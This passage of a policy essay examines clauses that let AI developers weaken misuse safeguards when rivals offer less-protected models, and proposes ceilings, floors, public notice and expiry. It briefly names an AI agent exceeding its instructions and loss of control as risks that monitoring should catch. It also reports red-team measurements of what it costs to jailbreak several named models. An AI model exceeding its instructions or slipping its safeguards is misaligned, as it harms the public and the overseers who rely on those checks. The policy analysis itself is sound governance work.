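An honest estimate of the existing risk in this example might run from 3% to 30%. Both ceilings fall inside that range, so a reviewer couldn't tell whether the total exceeded either one. A company could pick whichever estimate suited it, and the absolute limit would not constrain what it did.

Good evidence supports the objection. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk, linking capabilities to those levels or choosing the right safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers use terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without such conditions, developers may be unable to show that their thresholds and safeguards are set at the right level.

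However, a relative test that limits added harm also needs an estimate of the total. The 43% rise in the earlier example with 100 blocked attackers would be the same with 1,000, so a developer may know the percentage increase without knowing the total. But it can't tell from the percentage alone whether the added harm is small. If weaker safeguards raise the existing risk by a relative 2%, they cause 6 expected deaths a year when that risk is 3% and 60 when it is 30%. So a developer that says nobody can estimate total risk can't also claim to know that its change adds only a few deaths.

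The drafter can deal with some of the uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on the developer, which must keep its safeguards unless it can show that total risk is under the ceiling. The ceiling then has an effect even when the estimates are poor, although developers might rarely be able to use the clause.

A more practical approach is to convert the ceiling into testable requirements. For example, experts could decide once that any model scoring above 60 on a test of help with biological weapons must block 95% of dangerous requests, and that any model scoring above 80 must block 99%. Reviewers would check each model's test score and the share of dangerous requests it blocks, and the requirements would not change when a rival released a model. The conversion is still a judgement that could be wrong. It also ignores how many models are on sale, so someone would have to revisit the requirements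 as that number grew.

### Design choices

A ceiling doesn't prevent every failure, and a drafter can add other protections.

| Design choice | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Report results against a fixed date as well as against current models | Each step looks small while the total grows | A second set of tests, against tools that few people still use |
| Accept a reference model only if someone has judged its risks acceptable | One reckless release excuses others | Developers keep filters that an unprotected model has made useless |
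| Set a floor for safeguards | Protection falls to just above the laxest rival's | Somebody has to choose the number and update it |
| Limit how often or how far a developer may use the clause | Many small relaxations add up | A developer may have to wait to make a harmless change |
| Treat misuse, accidents and loss of control separately | Attackers' ability to switch excuses harms that don't involve switching | Some safeguards cover several dangers at once |
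| Give public notice | Protection weakens unseen | Attackers learn where to try |
| Require outside approval | A company decides a question on which it saves money | Delay, and a shortage of qualified reviewers |
| End the permission when the rival withdraws its model or protects it better | The relaxation outlasts its reason | Somebody has to keep checking the rival's model |

The dated baseline guards against drift, but the moving baseline also needs a definition. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that it is often unclear whether a baseline should include a company's own systems or only its competitors'. Here the baseline should exclude the company's own systems, because otherwise the company could release one weakly protected model and then cite it to justify the next.

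If a clause requires an acceptable reference model, as the EU code does for its lighter duties, a developer that wants to relax a safeguard must argue that a rival has shown less protection is enough, not just that the rival is more dangerous. This is a much better argument, but the requirement rules out relaxing when a safeguard is most likely to be useless, because anyone can download an equally capable model without filters. A drafter whose clause already has a ceiling and a floor can reasonably leave this requirement out.

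#### A floor for safeguards

The floor needs a unit of measurement, which could be the attacker's cost. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost varied more than a hundredfold between models. FAR.AI found no general method of getting past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. Getting past those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, and $24 was enough in Grok's weakest area.

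If Grok counted as a comparable model, a developer that only had to stay more protective than Grok could let the cost of attacking its own model in that area fall from $14,000 to $25. A floor of $10,000 would prevent this. The figure would need regular updates, since attacks may become cheaper as tools improve.

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, built entirely from defences that other developers already use. This makes it hard for a company to claim the standard is impossible to meet, but it also means the standard can't require more than the industry has already achieved.

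The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the ratings are based on how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the trick works and how easy it is to use. A floor could require a developer to fix any jailbreak above a certain rating. But GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work, or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

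#### Limits on use

A yearly allowance for each developer slows drift but can't replace the ceiling. If ten developers each used an allowance of 0.5 percentage points, they would add five points a year and take the total from 10% to 12% in about five months. A shared allowance for the whole industry would limit the combined increase, but it would reward whichever company used it first.

The clause should cover only misuse, because that is where users can substitute one model for another. It would exclude accidents, loss of control and structural risks, which arise when AI changes the systems and incentives around it. Williams and colleagues warn that structural risks might grow with each risky deployment. The division is awkward in practice because monitoring can catch both a criminal customer and an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. A developer should not be able to switch monitoring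 off merely because the criminal could use another model.

#### Notice, approval and expiry

A developer could give public notice without helping attackers much by announcing the capability area, the rival's model and the test results, and sharing the details of the weakened filter only with the reviewers. The developer should give notice before the change takes effect, so that the rival and outside researchers have time to point out mistakes.

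Anthropic's procedure requires its board and trustees to approve a decision in which marginal risk plays a major role, but outside reviewers would have less to lose from refusing approval. They would also need access to the rival's model or its developer. A private contract with one company can't guarantee that access, and a standards body or regulator is better placed to get it.

The permission to relax safeguards should expire on a set date, if no trigger has ended it sooner. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so a permission based on one might otherwise last forever, even after a new vaccine or a better filter had changed the balance of risks and benefits. A developer also should not be able to use the clause to justify publishing its own weights, because it couldn't restore the safeguards afterwards.

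A clause with most of these protections might read:

> A developer may weaken its safeguards against misuse in one capability area if outside reviewers confirm that the public can already use an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. In any twelve months, the developer's changes under this clause may together add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and the total chance must stay at or below 12%. The safeguards must still block at least 90% of dangerous requests in the agreed test. Before making a change, the developer must publish its reasons and its results against both current models and the tools of 2023. Permission ends after six months, or 30 days after the other developer withdraws its model or protects it equally well. This clause does not cover accidents or loss of control, and does not permit the release of weights.

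The numbers are placeholders. In the running example, OpenAI's clause could let the developer's block rate fall from 99% to just above the rival's 20%, while this clause would keep it at 90% or higher.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Few published proposals address marginal-risk clauses directly. Williams and colleagues said that nobody should accept comparison with competitors as a best practice without significant analysis and public discussion. They promised further briefs on what the industry and governments could do, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026.

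The Frontier Model Forum suggested that developers commit to safety standards as stringent as "the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards, publicly or privately, to make this possible. Sharing would help reviewers a great deal, but the strength of the commitment depends on how developers calculate the baseline. In the earlier example, where developers A and B each let through 5% of dangerous requests and C lets through 50%, the average is 20%, so A and B could both relax to 20%. That would raise the average to 30%, allowing them to relax again, and they would gradually approach C's 50%. If the baseline were the median instead, it would stay at 5% whatever C did.

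Companies may soon have a body that could write such rules. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes reported plans to model it on FINRA, the private organization that regulates US stockbrokers. It could set a shared minimum standard and approve exceptions, but it would be a weak check if the companies seeking exceptions controlled the votes.

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House plan called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plan is voluntary and focuses on internal controls and independent audits. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path to self-regulation, though with open questions. Auditors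 can check whether a company followed its marginal-risk clause, but they can't add an absolute limit if the clause lacks one.

Britain has also avoided mandatory rules so far. In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described work on practices that could later inform formal standards, and said the institute did not want to impose requirements on developers.

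California's SB 53 likewise lets companies design their own practices, but it requires them to disclose those practices and gives the state ways to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out the law, treats the level of detail in companies' frameworks as a choice the state still has to make. When it decides, California could ask every developer with a marginal-risk clause to state its baseline, floor and ceiling. The state would not have to pick the numbers, and readers could at least compare them.

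Beyond disclosure, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "consensus safeguards today" and for governments to require developers, and the companies that run or sell access to their models, to secure the systems they control. If the safeguards were compulsory for everyone, OpenAI would have fewer rivals with weaker safeguards to cite as a reason for relaxing its own.

The US proposal closest to an absolute limit is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies.

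Under such a scale, a model's safeguards would depend on its own hazard, not on how careless its rivals are. But a US law can't recall an open-weight model that a Chinese company has already released. American developers would still argue that some required filters no longer stop anyone, so Congress or the agencies would have to decide whether to allow exceptions and on what terms.
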